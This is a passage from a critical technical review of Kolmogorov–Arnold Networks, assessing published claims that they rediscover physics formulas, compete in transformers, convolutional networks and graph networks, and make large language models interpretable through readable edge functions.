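The first group linked the signature to μ_r and λ, repeating the DeepMind result. The second linked the injectivity radius to the length of a short geodesic by an inequality that was already well known. The third involved the cusp volume V, the volume inside the largest possible tube around the knot. Liu and colleagues give this relation as V = μ_r·λ and call it true by definition.

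That relation can't be right as printed, because it gives a volume of −35.6 for knot 12a52. The parallelogram has base λ and height μ_i, so its area is λμ_i, and the cusp volume is half of that. The network may well have learned the correct relation, and someone may then have mislabelled the variable. Either way, the researchers could identify the relation as a definition only because they already knew the definition.

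Liu and colleagues therefore claimed no new discovery, and Wang puts "new" in quotation marks when describing the three relations in the 2026 thesis. The search still has some value as a method because it found the signature relation without anyone choosing the signature as the target. But the dataset contained the right invariants because DeepMind's mathematicians had selected them.

### The mobility edge

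The second study in the original paper is about Anderson localization. Disorder in a material can trap electron waves in one place, and if all of them are trapped, the material does not conduct. In three dimensions, electrons at some energies are trapped while others spread through the material. The energy that separates the two is called the mobility edge.

Physicists also study mobility edges in one-dimensional models, where the electron moves along a chain of sites whose energies follow a pattern that never quite repeats. Liu and colleagues simulated three such models and calculated for each electron state

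D = −log(Σ p_n²) / log N

where p_n is the probability of finding the electron at site n and N is the number of sites. If the electron sits at a single site, D is 0. If it is spread evenly over all N sites, each p_n is 1/N and D is 1. The KAN learned to classify states as trapped or extended, and the boundary between its two answers is its estimate of the mobility edge.

Theorists had already derived exact formulas for all three models. Liu and colleagues present the work as the story of Alice, an imaginary doctoral student who does not know these formulas, but they knew the formulas themselves when they made her choices.

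In the first model, Alice fixes the final function as a sigmoid, which suits a two-way classification. She also assumes that the boundary has the form λ = h(E), where λ is now the strength of the pattern and E is the energy. This leaves only one curve to learn, and the KAN learned it well, but any curve-fitting method could have done the same.

### How close is the automatic formula?

The generalized Aubry–André model has an extra parameter α, which changes the shape of the pattern. The exact mobility edge is

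αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

Alice trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN, sees that most curves look like lines or parabolas, and restricts the function library to those two. The program then returns a formula that classifies 99.0% of the states correctly:

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

Dividing by 21.06 makes it comparable with the exact result:

αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 + 0.07E² + 0.03E + 0.17α² + 0.04α = 0

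The formula's two main terms are right. Its coefficient of λ is only 7% too high, but its constant is 29% too large. When α is zero, the exact edge is at λ = 1 for every energy, while the formula gives 1.21 for E = 0 and 1.04 for E = 2. The small terms partly offset the error in the constant, so they are not just noise.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could cross out the small terms and round the coefficients to small integers, which would bring the formula close to the true answer. But 2.59 rounds to 3, which gives αE + 2λ − 3 = 0 and moves the edge at α = 0 from λ = 1 to λ = 1.5. Only someone who already knew the answer would have a reason to round to 2. The accuracy of 99.0% is little help, because an error in the boundary affects only the states near it.

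Here too, a simpler method was available. The exact edge and the KAN's formula are both quadratic polynomials in the inputs. Logistic regression on the four inputs, their squares and their products can represent the exact edge with 15 coefficients.

### A harder model and more guidance

In the modified Aubry–André model, the electron can jump between distant sites, and a parameter p controls how quickly the chance of a jump falls with distance. The exact edge is λ·cosh(p) = E + e^p. The table lists Alice's attempts to find it.

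| What Alice does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN | About 75% |
| Trains a [4,3,1,1] KAN instead | 98.4% |
| Lets the program name all its curves | 97.1% |
| Prunes the network to [4,2,1,1] | 97.7% |
| Makes most curves not involving p lines or parabolas | 97.7% |
| Then guesses cosh for the curves on p | 96.6% |
| Or guesses parabolas for the curves on p | 95.4% |
| (Exact formula) | 98.6% |

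The pruned network has the same shape as the one that failed at the start, so the first attempt failed because of training. A user who had stopped there might have concluded that the network was too small.

None of the formulas resembles the exact one. Even when the user correctly guesses cosh, the result contains cosh(0.11p+0.4) inside a square multiplied by 2,572, and another cosh of about half of p. The formula for the exact edge has three short terms. Liu and colleagues describe the process as a knob that lets the user trade accuracy for simplicity. The formulas do get shorter with more guidance, but a shorter formula is not necessarily closer to the law, and here the guidance did not lead to the exact formula.

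Liu and colleagues argue that Alice would have done worse with a symbolic regression program, but they did not try one on the same data.

### The case studies in KAN 2.0

*KAN 2.0: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Meet Science*, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, applies its multiplication nodes and formula compiler to physics problems that all have known answers.

| Problem | Known answer | What the researchers supplied |
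|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantities of an oscillator | Two energies and angular momentum | The equations of motion |
| Lagrangian of a pendulum | ½v² − (1 − cos q) | The term ½v² as a starting point |
| Lagrangian of a relativistic particle | A kinetic term minus the position q | The same start, and part of the kinetic term's form |
| Hidden symmetry of a black hole | A new time coordinate | The space coordinates and the goal |
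| Stress in a stretched material | The neo-Hookean law | A linear law and, for one formula, an extra variable |

**Conserved quantities** stay constant as a system moves. For an oscillator in two dimensions, with positions x and y and momenta p_x and p_y, three networks that differed only in their random seed learned the energy in the x direction, the energy in the y direction and the angular momentum xp_y − yp_x. Training penalised any change in the networks' output over time, which the researchers calculated from the known equations of motion.

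All three answers are sums or differences of two products, and the network's hidden layer consisted of two multiplication nodes. The training goal doesn't favour these three, because any combination of conserved quantities is also conserved, and so is xy + p_xp_y, which is just as short. For an unknown system, a researcher would not know how many seeds to try or when the list was complete. Earlier work had used the same training goal with MLPs.

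A Lagrangian is a single function from which the equations of motion follow. For the pendulum, the network kept the supplied term ½v² and learned a cosine for the rest. For the relativistic particle, automatic fitting failed on the kinetic term, so the researchers fixed its inner function as a quadratic and fitted the outer one. For that outer function, they chose x^(−1/2) over a square root that fitted slightly better, reasoning that kinetic energy has no upper limit.

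This argument is correct for the kinetic energy but not for the Lagrangian. The velocity term of the relativistic Lagrangian is −√(1−v²), with v as a fraction of the speed of light, and it stays finite. At v = 0.6, this term gives the correct acceleration of 0.51 for a unit force on a unit mass, while the term in the paper gives 0.19. Describing a relativistic particle therefore requires the square root that the researchers rejected. If they generated the training data from their own formula, x^(−1/2) was right for those data, but the data did not describe a relativistic particle. When two curves fit almost equally well, researchers can use prior knowledge to choose between them, but they may choose the wrong one.

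**The black hole** example offers the clearest comparison between a KAN and an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP). After Karl Schwarzschild described the space and time around a black hole, physicists took 17 years to find coordinates in which space looks flat at each moment. Liu and Tegmark later showed that an MLP can find this transformation in minutes. *KAN 2.0* then repeated the exercise with the space coordinates fixed, so the KAN only had to learn how much to shift time at each distance from the centre.

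The KAN is then a single spline, and its loss stuck at 10⁻³, while the MLP's fell to 10⁻⁸. Both the correct shift and its negative solve the equations, and the KAN had learned one on the left and the other on the right, with a bad join between them. This didn't happen with about one random seed in three. Training the KAN to copy the MLP's solution and then refining its grid reduced the loss to 10⁻¹⁵.

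The researchers simulated the material using the neo-Hookean law, which relates a material's stress to a 3×3 matrix F that describes its deformation. For one component of the stress, a network that started from the simpler linear law reached a loss of 6×10⁻³. When the researchers added the determinant of F as an input, the loss fell to 2×10⁻⁴. Replacing the network's learned curves with named functions then produced the exact law, with a loss of 3×10⁻¹¹. The determinant appears inside a logarithm in the law, so the researchers had supplied the hardest part of the answer by adding it.

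*KAN 2.0* says that the software's purpose is to make guesses easy to test, and that rediscovering the formulas is not the main point, "given that prior knowledge skews the process".

### New formulas for photonic crystals

Ghorashi, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim of novelty in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Topological Photonics*. Several of them, including Liu and Tegmark, also worked on the original KAN paper. A photonic crystal is a material whose permittivity, which determines how strongly it slows light, varies in a repeating pattern. Some patterns have topological properties that let light travel along an edge without scattering from small defects. Designers would like to identify these patterns without simulating each one.

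The researchers simulated 40,000 two-dimensional crystals that look the same after a half-turn, then moved the centre of each pattern in three known ways to get 160,000 examples. Nine numbers describe each pattern as a sum of waves, and the task was to assign the crystal's lowest band of light to one of eight symmetry classes. After pruning, the KAN used only three of the nine numbers and four hidden nodes, and it was more than 99% accurate. Symbolic fitting turned it into eight formulas, one for each class, with 99% accuracy.

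The researchers then tested the formulas on new cases by using them to design 2,000 crystals with a chosen class and simulating the results. The training crystals varied smoothly, but these designs also had versions made of just two materials, which are easier to build. More than 99% had the intended class when the materials were similar, and more than 92% did when the permittivity of one was twelve times that of the other. The formulas did as well as the network or better at every stage.

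This is good evidence that the formulas work beyond the training data, but it comes from simulations by the same team, who did not build any of the crystals for the study.

The formulas may also be more complicated than the rule behind them. Ghorashi and colleagues note that perturbation theory, a standard approximation for weak patterns, predicts that the same three coefficients matter. It also suggests how they matter. Low-frequency light gathers where the permittivity is high. If one of the three waves has a positive coefficient, its permittivity peaks at the centre, which favours a light wave that is unchanged by a half-turn. A negative coefficient favours one that changes sign. Three coefficients, each positive or negative, give eight combinations, which matches the number of classes.

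This rule should classify most of the training crystals correctly because their patterns are weak, with each coefficient between −1 and 1 and an average permittivity of 20. Comparing the eight formulas with the three signs would show how much the formulas add.

### Other claims from 2025 and 2026

He and colleagues also looked for a mass formula for the baryon decuplet, the particle family whose omega mass they predicted. Physicists have known the formula since the 1960s. The KAN's result, after expansion, was

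−8.67Y² − 174.21Y + 20.66I² + 6.65I + 1358.48

He and colleagues rearranged it by hand into

−90.51Y² − 672.27Y + 348.03·I(I+1) + 689.73

The coefficients changed so much because the two inputs carry the same information. All four types of particle in the decuplet satisfy Y = 2I − 2, and substituting this relation reduces both formulas to −3.5Y² − 150.2Y + 1385.8. I(I+1) can therefore have any coefficient without changing the predicted masses, as long as the other coefficients are adjusted to compensate.

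In the known law, the coefficient of Y² is minus a quarter of the coefficient of I(I+1). The formula from He et al. comes close, with −90.5 instead of −87.0. But the difference is 3.5 whatever coefficient is chosen for I(I+1), so choosing a large one only makes the difference look small. The data support a nearly straight line in Y, which physicists call the equal-spacing rule. Subtracting the masses is enough to show this, since the steps between neighbouring particles are 153, 148 and 139 MeV.

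In finance, Seow used a KAN to produce a formula for the price of catastrophe bonds. No exact formula exists for the pricing model, so analysts estimate prices by slow simulation. Seow started from a known approximate price and trained the KAN only on the correction to it. On 90,000 simulated prices not used in training, the formula had an average error of 0.483%.

The formula is new and could save computing time, but it approximates an existing model. The test prices also came from the same ranges as the training prices. Some of the accuracy comes from the starting approximation, so the KAN's contribution depends on how large the error was without the KAN.

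Engineers have also applied KANs to materials. In *Accurately Models the Relationship Between Physical Response and Structure Using Kolmogorov–Arnold Network*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied how the Poisson's ratio of a hexagonal elastic lattice changes sign as the lattice deforms. Poisson's ratio describes how much a material narrows when stretched, and a material with a negative ratio gets wider.

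### The network as a collaborator

Supporters of KANs do not claim that the networks make discoveries by themselves. Liu and colleagues prefer AI that helps scientists over "AI scientists". They argue that scientists in different fields disagree about which functions are simple, so no fixed training goal can capture what they all want. They compare functions to a language that a KAN and a scientist can share, and expect KANs to be only one of several such languages.

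*KAN 2.0* adds that a formula is not always the right goal. In biology or chemistry, learning which variables matter, or that two of them act independently, may already be useful. Ruehle (2025), who also co-wrote the original paper, argues in the talk *Interpretable AI for Scientific Discovery* that science often requires results people can understand, while neural networks are opaque, depend on arbitrary choices and make errors that are hard to detect.

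By this standard, a person may steer the network, and the test is whether a scientist gets further with a KAN than with other tools. The photonic crystals are the best example in favour, since the researchers obtained formulas and used them to design something. Alice's story is weaker evidence, because its authors already knew what result Alice had to reach.

Mathematicians also used a neural network to arrive at the natural slope, which led to a theorem. But that network was an ordinary MLP, and they studied it with a standard method for ranking its inputs. To show that a KAN's readable curves help, researchers would have to give scientists an unsolved problem and compare their progress using a KAN, an MLP with input ranking, and a symbolic regression program.

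## Does it work inside transformers, image networks and graph networks?

Most large AI systems are more than plain MLPs, but the common designs all contain a part that a KAN layer can replace. In a transformer, that part is the feed-forward layer, which is normally an MLP with one hidden layer. Attention layers move information between tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image), and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. In an image transformer with 86.6 million parameters, these MLPs hold about two thirds of the total.

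A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A 3×3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by nine weights and adds the products. The KAN version replaces each weight with a learned curve, so the filter is a small KAN layer with nine inputs and one output. Graph networks work on data such as molecules. Each node typically adds up its neighbours' values and passes the result through an MLP, which a KAN can replace.

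### Swapping in standard KAN layers

Yang and Wang replaced the MLPs in the Vision Transformer (ViT) with standard KAN layers and tested the result on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.9% in the smallest network and from 78.8% to 62.9% in the middle one, and the largest failed to train. The KAN versions had more than twice as many parameters as the originals.

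In 2024, Yang and Wang proposed the Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer (KAT) to address three problems they saw in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: slow B-splines, the computation needed for a separate function on every connection, and starting weights that let the signal's size drift from layer to layer.

### How the Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer works

KAT uses the grouped rational functions described in the section on basis functions. Output j of a layer is

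y_j = Σ_i w_{ji} F_{g(i)}(x_i)

where g(i) is the group of input i, F_{g(i)} is the function that this group shares, and w_{ji} is an ordinary weight. In a layer with 768 inputs and eight groups, 96 inputs share each function. All connections from one group have a curve of the same shape, and the weight only stretches, shrinks or flips it.

The groups' rational functions share a numerator and differ only in the denominator. Each layer therefore has 6 + 8×4 = 38 coefficients for its curves. The largest KAT has 24 such layers, so 912 of its 86.6 million parameters determine the shapes of its curves.

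The starting weights are chosen to keep the variance of the signal constant. If a layer has d inputs with mean zero and variance V, each output has variance d·Var(w)·E[F(x)²], where E is the average. Setting this equal to V gives

Var(w) = α/d, with α = V/E[F(x)²]

For ReLU, which removes half of the signal's average square, α is 2. With 768 inputs, the weights need a variance of 2/768, or about 0.0026. For silu, α is about 2.8. Yang and Wang give the correct values in their table but print the formula for α upside down in the text. Following the text would shrink the variance to about an eighth in each layer that starts with silu.

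In each KAT block, the rational functions in the first layer start as close approximations of the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and those in the second layer start as close approximations of silu. A new block is therefore almost exactly an ordinary MLP with silu activations, and it can reuse the weights of a trained ViT.

### The ImageNet results

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but an improved training recipe. FlashKAT is the faster program by Raffel and Chen, who retrained the networks for a 2026 conference paper.

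| Parameters | ViT | DeiT | KAT | FlashKAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 72.7 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| 22.1 million | 78.8 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| 86.6 million | 79.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.2 |

KAT's lead over DeiT falls from 2.4 percentage points in the smallest network to 0.5 in the largest. Yang and Wang emphasise the largest network's 3.2-point lead over ViT, but DeiT is the fairer baseline because KAT mostly follows its recipe. When the networks label every pixel of a scene, KAT's lead over DeiT also shrinks, from 2.6 points to 0.2 in the larger network. KAT's attention layers also used an initialisation scheme from 2023, two years after DeiT, so some of the gain may not come from the KAN layers.

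Yang and Wang tested the three changes separately on the smallest network.

| Basis | Shared in groups | New starting weights | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-spline | No | No | 64.9% | 43 hours |
| B-spline | Yes | No | 62.2% | 20 hours |
| B-spline | Yes | Yes | 73.0% | 20 hours |
| Rational | Yes | No | 53.2% | 12 hours |
| Rational | No | Yes | 74.8% | 38 hours |
| Rational | Yes | Yes | 74.6% | 12 hours |

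The starting weights made the largest difference to accuracy, adding 10.8 points with grouped B-splines and 21.4 with grouped rational functions. Much of the failure of the direct swap therefore came from initialisation. Sharing functions lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and cut the training time by two thirds.

Yang and Wang also tested ViT with its ordinary MLP and a learned rational activation. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 73.6%, about half of KAT's improvement. Increasing the number of groups from 8 to 32 brought no further gain.

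Raffel and Chen's results confirm KAT's accuracy, and their program, FlashKAT, removes most of the slowdown in training described earlier. On an H200 processor, the largest ViT trained on 2,457 images per second and FlashKAT on 1,802. They put the remaining gap at about 25%, but by their figures FlashKAT takes 36% to 42% longer than ViT to train on the same number of images. A laboratory could use that time to train the MLP version for longer, and the larger KAT might not keep its lead of about half a point.

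### Language models with ten random starts

Language models are a separate test, since a layer that helps to classify photographs may not help to predict text. Alves and Vicente (July 2026) trained transformers with 13.8 million parameters on BabyLM, a collection of about ten million words that includes speech addressed to children. They compared four feed-forward layers, training each version from ten random starts:

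- a plain MLP;
- a gated MLP (SwiGLU), the usual choice in large language models, in which one set of hidden values multiplies another;
- a layer with Chebyshev polynomials shared in groups;
- the grouped rational layer from KAT.

The main test was BLiMP, a set of 59,875 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers also used a supplement to BLiMP and EWoK, a test of world knowledge. All scores are percentages. A lower validation loss means the model predicts unseen text better.

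| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss | BLiMP | Supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP | 3.770 | 63.03 | 54.11 | 50.21 |
| Chebyshev | 3.781 | 62.77 | 53.95 | 49.73 |
| Rational | 3.800 | 63.13 | 54.02 | 50.36 |
| Plain MLP | 3.820 | 62.44 | 54.42 | 49.77 |

Both KAN variants predicted text better than the plain MLP. The differences in loss were small but much larger than the variation between random starts. The rational layer's lead of 0.020, for example, means it gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. But the gated MLP, the standard choice, predicted text best, so the comparison is no reason to prefer a KAN layer.

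The better prediction also did not carry over to the grammar tests. All four versions scored between 62.4% and 63.1% on BLiMP. The rational layer's 0.69-point lead over the plain MLP was statistically reliable, but the plain MLP scored highest on the supplement. Alves and Vicente call this a reversal, which is a little strong for the rational layer, because its 0.40-point deficit there could easily be chance. Their broader conclusion that no version has a consistent advantage fits the data. EWoK doesn't help distinguish the versions, since they all scored at about chance level.

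The ranking of the layers also depended on the text. On an earlier test corpus of 60,000 short conversations with a chatbot that plays a fish, the plain MLP tied with the Chebyshev layer and had a slightly lower loss than the rational layer.

### Larger language models

Alves and Vicente then trained models with about 286 million parameters on web text to compare the rational layer with a gated MLP. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model uses to encode one byte of unseen text. CORE is a combined score on a set of standard tasks.

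| Model | Steps | Bits per byte | CORE | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP | 2,520 | 0.8464 | 0.154 | 508,000 |
| Rational, 4 groups | 2,520 | 0.8904 | 0.128 | 290,000 |
| Rational, 8 groups | 2,520 | 0.9030 | 0.116 | 290,000 |

After the same number of training steps, the better rational model needed about 5% more bits than the MLP. It also processed text at little more than half the speed, so a comparison at equal training time would have favoured the MLP even more. A faster implementation might narrow the speed gap but would not change the result at equal steps.

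The researchers continued training a version with four groups to step 5,040, using lower learning rates and a restarted schedule. It reached 0.8616 bits per byte, still worse than the MLP's result after half as many steps. They do not treat this as a comparison of the two designs, because they changed the training recipe and did not train the MLP further.

The paper also warns against drawing conclusions about scaling from the larger experiments, because each result comes from a single short run. According to the paper, a convincing test would need at least 10,000 steps for both designs, several random starts, and models of intermediate size to show whether the gap closes. The results are therefore evidence against these particular layers under this training recipe, but they don't show whether better-tuned KAN layers could compete.

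Even 286 million parameters is small for a language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* found no convincing demonstration of KANs at the scale of large language models.

### Convolutional networks

Mohan, Wang and Zhu (2024), in *KANs for Computer Vision*, tried KAN filters on the MNIST digits. The classifier after the filters could be an MLP or another KAN.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
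|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network, small | 34,000 | 97.9% |
| Ordinary convolutional network, medium | 157,000 | 99.10% |
| KAN filters, one-layer classifier | 7,400 | 98.53% |
| KAN filters, two-layer MLP classifier | 163,700 | 98.58% |
| KAN filters, KAN classifier | 94,200 | 98.90% |

The smallest KAN version beat an ordinary network more than four times its size, which suggests that curves can make very small filters more useful. Among the larger networks, the ordinary one was more accurate than a KAN version of about the same size. Mohan and colleagues conclude that convolutional KANs can be more accurate than standard networks, but in their tests this was true only against the small baseline.

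MNIST is too easy to show whether the advantage lasts. In *Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) tested a KAN version of AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, on ImageNet. It fell far behind the original. The comparison was loose, because they trained the KAN themselves but took an already trained AlexNet from a software library, and they matched the number of parameters only approximately. They did their detailed tuning on MNIST, since trying 24 settings on ImageNet would have taken about 1,150 days of processor time.

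The best results come from a design that gives up one-variable functions. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller (2025), in *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, put the inputs of a layer into pairs and learn functions of two variables. With four inputs, for example, one output is

y = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₃, x₄)

The program stores each function's values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. With 20 intervals in each direction, a function has 21×21 = 441 stored values, but computing its output for any input uses only the four at the corners of the input's grid cell. There are half as many functions as connections, so the layer does about two multiplications per connection, compared with one in an ordinary layer, and has about 220 times as many parameters.

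At equal accuracy, convolutional networks with these layers needed 1.6 to 2.1 times fewer operations than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 times fewer on ImageNet. These figures cover only running a trained network, and the saving in time may be smaller. On an H100 processor, a large layer of this kind was about eight times slower than an ordinary layer of the same shape, although it needs only twice the operations. If convolutional networks slow down as much per operation, the ImageNet network would take longer to run than an ordinary one. Layers with 32 inputs and outputs were only about 2.5 times slower, so networks with small layers could still save time.

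A person can view each of these functions as a heat map, like the pair terms in an additive model. But a layer connecting 100 nodes to 100 others would have 5,000 heat maps. The inputs are also paired by their order, so the two variables in a map may be unrelated.

### Graph networks

For graphs, the most closely matched comparison is by Yang and Wang, who put their grouped rational layer into a graph transformer with about 500,000 parameters and changed nothing else in the set-up.

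| Task | With MLP | With grouped rational layer |
|---|---|---|
| ZINC, a property of molecules (error) | 0.226 ± 0.014 | 0.211 ± 0.013 |
| CLUSTER, classifying nodes (accuracy) | 73.2% ± 0.6 | 74.1% ± 0.6 |
| PATTERN, classifying nodes (accuracy) | 84.81% ± 0.07 | 85.29% ± 0.07 |

The layer did better on all three tasks. The improvement on PATTERN is about seven times the reported variation, but the improvement on ZINC is about the same size as the variation and could be due to chance.

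*Kolmogorov-Arnold graph neural networks for chemically informed prediction tasks on inorganic nanomaterials* (2025) reports significant gains in classification from replacing the MLPs in three types of graph network with KANs. The three types had differed in accuracy with MLPs but performed about equally well with KANs. However, the gains often required more trainable parameters, which might also have improved the MLPs.

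### What the variants that scale gave up

Liu and colleagues proposed KANs so that a person could read a separate curve on each connection. The transformer variants that perform as well as ordinary networks have mostly dropped these separate curves. Yang and Wang write that their layer "is not a pure KAN model", and they say they aim for expressiveness rather than readability.

Designs that kept a function on every connection did worse in language models. In Alves and Vicente's BabyLM tests, a B-spline KAN scored about 59% on BLiMP, roughly four points below the versions with shared functions. A design with a tiny MLP on each connection, which computes a one-variable function without splines, also scored about 59%. In a larger test with about 125 million parameters, the tiny-MLP design had a perplexity of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an ordinary MLP of the same size. Perplexity is roughly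 the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. This larger test was also a single run.

In Yang and Wang's ablation, the version with separate functions instead of shared ones was the most accurate, at 74.8%, but it took three times as long to train. For small images, the main obstacle was therefore training time, and a faster program could make less sharing practical. But the gain was 0.2 points, so developers who care only about accuracy have little reason to accept the longer training.

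The shared functions reveal little. Yang and Wang plotted the trained functions of the 22-million-parameter KAT and found that those within a layer looked alike and most were close to the identity. A layer whose function is the identity is just a weight matrix, so the plots mainly show that the layer's computation is in its weights. Explaining those weights takes the same methods as explaining an MLP.

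## Do readable edge functions make a large network understandable?

Transformers that share a few curves within each layer have few functions to inspect, so the claim that KANs are readable depends on networks with a separate function on every connection. Alves and Vicente trained a small language model of this kind and examined every edge function. Their audit is probably the most thorough evidence so far on whether readable parts make a large network understandable.

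### The case for yes

An edge function is an exact part of the computation, because what it adds to the next node does not depend on the other inputs. An MLP has no such functions, so Alves and Vicente drew the nearest substitute by varying one input of an MLP layer while holding the others at zero. The resulting curve can be wrong when the other inputs change. For example, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x+y) starts to respond to x at x = 0 when y is 0, but at x = −2 when y is 2.

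Because the curves are exact, a person can rank them, delete one or redraw one and know which part of the computation has changed. Each plot also represents several parameters. *seqKAN* (2025), which adapts KANs to sequential data, attributes their interpretability to this grouping of parameters into curves that a user may recognise. *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* (2026) includes plots of curves from two small KANs, each with its best-fitting named function. The MLP in the same study has 8,513 weights, none of which corresponds to a function of the input.

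A KAN also needs no second model to explain it. Researchers often study large networks with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal values into simpler features and reproduces those values only approximately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, designs such as KANs preserve more information about the original computation than these approximations do.

In very small networks, the curves explain the whole network. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025) describes KANs trained to classify certain numbers from algebra. Pruning a KAN with one hidden layer left a single hidden node. In a smaller KAN with one input and one output, the learned curve was monotonic over a wide range and crossed zero only once, so over that range the classifier just compares its input with a threshold.

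### From parts to whole

This step gets harder once a network has hidden layers, because the curves in later layers act on unnamed sums whose scale and direction are arbitrary. Even small networks have this problem. One of the KANs in *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* has 25 edges between its two hidden layers, and the paper's plots omit them. *CVKAN* (2025), which extends KANs to complex numbers, describes depth as a general limit on the interpretability of KANs.

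None of the curves in Alves and Vicente's language model has a named input. Each of the model's six feed-forward layers is a single KAN layer that takes 384 numbers describing a token and produces 384 new ones, each the sum of 384 curves. If someone could read every curve to within 0.01, their estimate of a single output of one layer could still be off by as much as 3.84, and would typically be off by about 0.2 if the errors were independent.

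Each layer also acts on the results of earlier layers. Leaving attention aside, a route through all six KAN layers uses one edge in each, and 384⁵ routes, or about 8 trillion, connect a given input of the first layer to a given output of the last. A person could know the shape of every edge function and still not know which routes matter for a given sentence.

A network isn't necessarily impossible to understand just because it has many edges. Engineers understand chips with billions of transistors because the transistors form standard modules with known functions. A large KAN might be understandable in the same way if its curves fell into a few types, or if small groups of edges had identifiable roles. The audit tested whether the curves fell into a few types.

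### An audit of 884,736 curves

The audited model was trained on the fish-chatbot conversations. Alves and Vicente reconstructed each curve at 200 points and measured how far it departed from the best straight line, as a fraction of the curve's size. By this measure, 87.8% of the edges were clearly nonlinear, with a score above 0.1, and only 0.4% were practically inactive. So a straight line is a poor summary of about 777,000 curves. The substitute curves for an MLP were almost as nonlinear, with a median score of 0.27 compared with 0.28 for the audited model, so nonlinearity does not distinguish the two designs.

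The researchers then looked for a small set of basic shapes whose weighted sums could reproduce all the curves in a layer. Four shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation. They also tried to fit a line, a quadratic, a cubic, a sigmoid, tanh and x·silu(x) to each of the 50 most active curves in each layer. In the main audit, at least one of these formulas reached an R² above 0.99 for 93.3% of the curves.

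With a grid size of only 2, both results looked like the regularity a reader would need, but they changed when the researchers trained the model with finer grids.

| Grid size | Validation loss | Active curves fitted by a simple formula | Variation explained by four shapes | Same, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% | 75% | 65% |

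For the control in the last column, the researchers ran the same analysis on randomly initialized, untrained networks. At grid size 2, every edge is a weighted sum of the same six functions (five bumps and the silu term), so six shapes are always enough and four are nearly enough. The 99.9% therefore reflects the choice of basis, regardless of what the network has learned. Even a real set of four shapes would help less than it seems, because describing each edge would still take four numbers, or 3.5 million for the whole model.

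The coarse grid also explains much of why simple formulas fit so well. A cubic spline with two intervals is two cubic polynomials joined smoothly. It has five free coefficients, only one more than a single cubic, and a cubic was the formula that fitted most often. Finer grids give the curves much more freedom. In untrained networks at grid size 2, simple formulas fitted about 63% of the most active curves. Training raised this to between 93% and 97%, so it did make these curves simpler, but it accounts for only about a third of the final figure.

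Alves and Vicente describe the losses in the table as comparable and attribute the change to the grid. "Comparable" is a little generous, because the loss at grid size 10 is 0.083 higher than at 2, while all the designs they compared on this text ended within about 0.012 of one another. Some of the roughness may come from poorer training, but at grid size 5 the loss had risen by only 0.024 and simple formulas already failed for four out of five curves.

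In this model, the coarsest grid also gave the best predictions, so simple curves did not come at the expense of accuracy. The result held up on different text. On BabyLM, simple formulas fitted 92.8% of the most active curves at grid size 2, compared with 64.3% in an untrained network. But a cubic that relates one number to another is not yet an explanation when neither number has a known meaning. The researchers warn that "high-fidelity curve fits should not be mistaken for symbolic laws". Before claiming more, they would want a proper formula search, with a program such as PySR, and tests outside the fitted range.

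The audit's one practical use was choosing which edges to prune. Removing the least active 20–25% of the edges raised the loss by less than 0.005, whereas removing even 10% at random did more damage than removing the least active 30%. The ranking is computed from the curves, without running any data through the network. An MLP tolerated similar cuts when the researchers removed the hidden units with the weakest activity on data. With 30% removed, the loss rose by 0.008 in the KAN and 0.011 in the MLP. Pruning identifies parts the network can do without, but it still leaves more than 660,000 curves to explain.

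Those curves also account for only about 5.3 million of the model's 9.8 million parameters, at six per edge. Most of the rest are in the attention layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers, which are the same as in any transformer. Alves and Vicente add that any claim about a circuit, a group of parts that together carry out some task, would need separate experiments that intervene on those parts.

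### Nodes with more than one meaning

Searching for names assumes that each hidden node has a meaning. This assumption often fails in ordinary networks because of superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of n dimensions representing many more than n features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a layer with more features than nodes cannot give each feature its own node, so some nodes must respond to several features. The fish model distinguishes 2,393 tokens with 384 numbers, so it cannot reserve one number for each token, let alone each idea.

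The design of a KAN does not prevent one node from storing several features. Suppose three features r, g and b are each either 0 or 1. A KAN of shape [3,1,3] can store all three in its one hidden node. If the first three edge functions are straight lines, the node can hold r + 2g + 4b, which gives each of the eight combinations its own value from 0 to 7. The output edge for r then needs a curve that equals 1 at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and 0 at the even values. The curve for g equals 1 only at 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the curve for b equals 1 only from 4 upwards. Anyone can plot these six functions, but the node has no single meaning. For example, a value of 5 means that r and b are 1 and g is 0.

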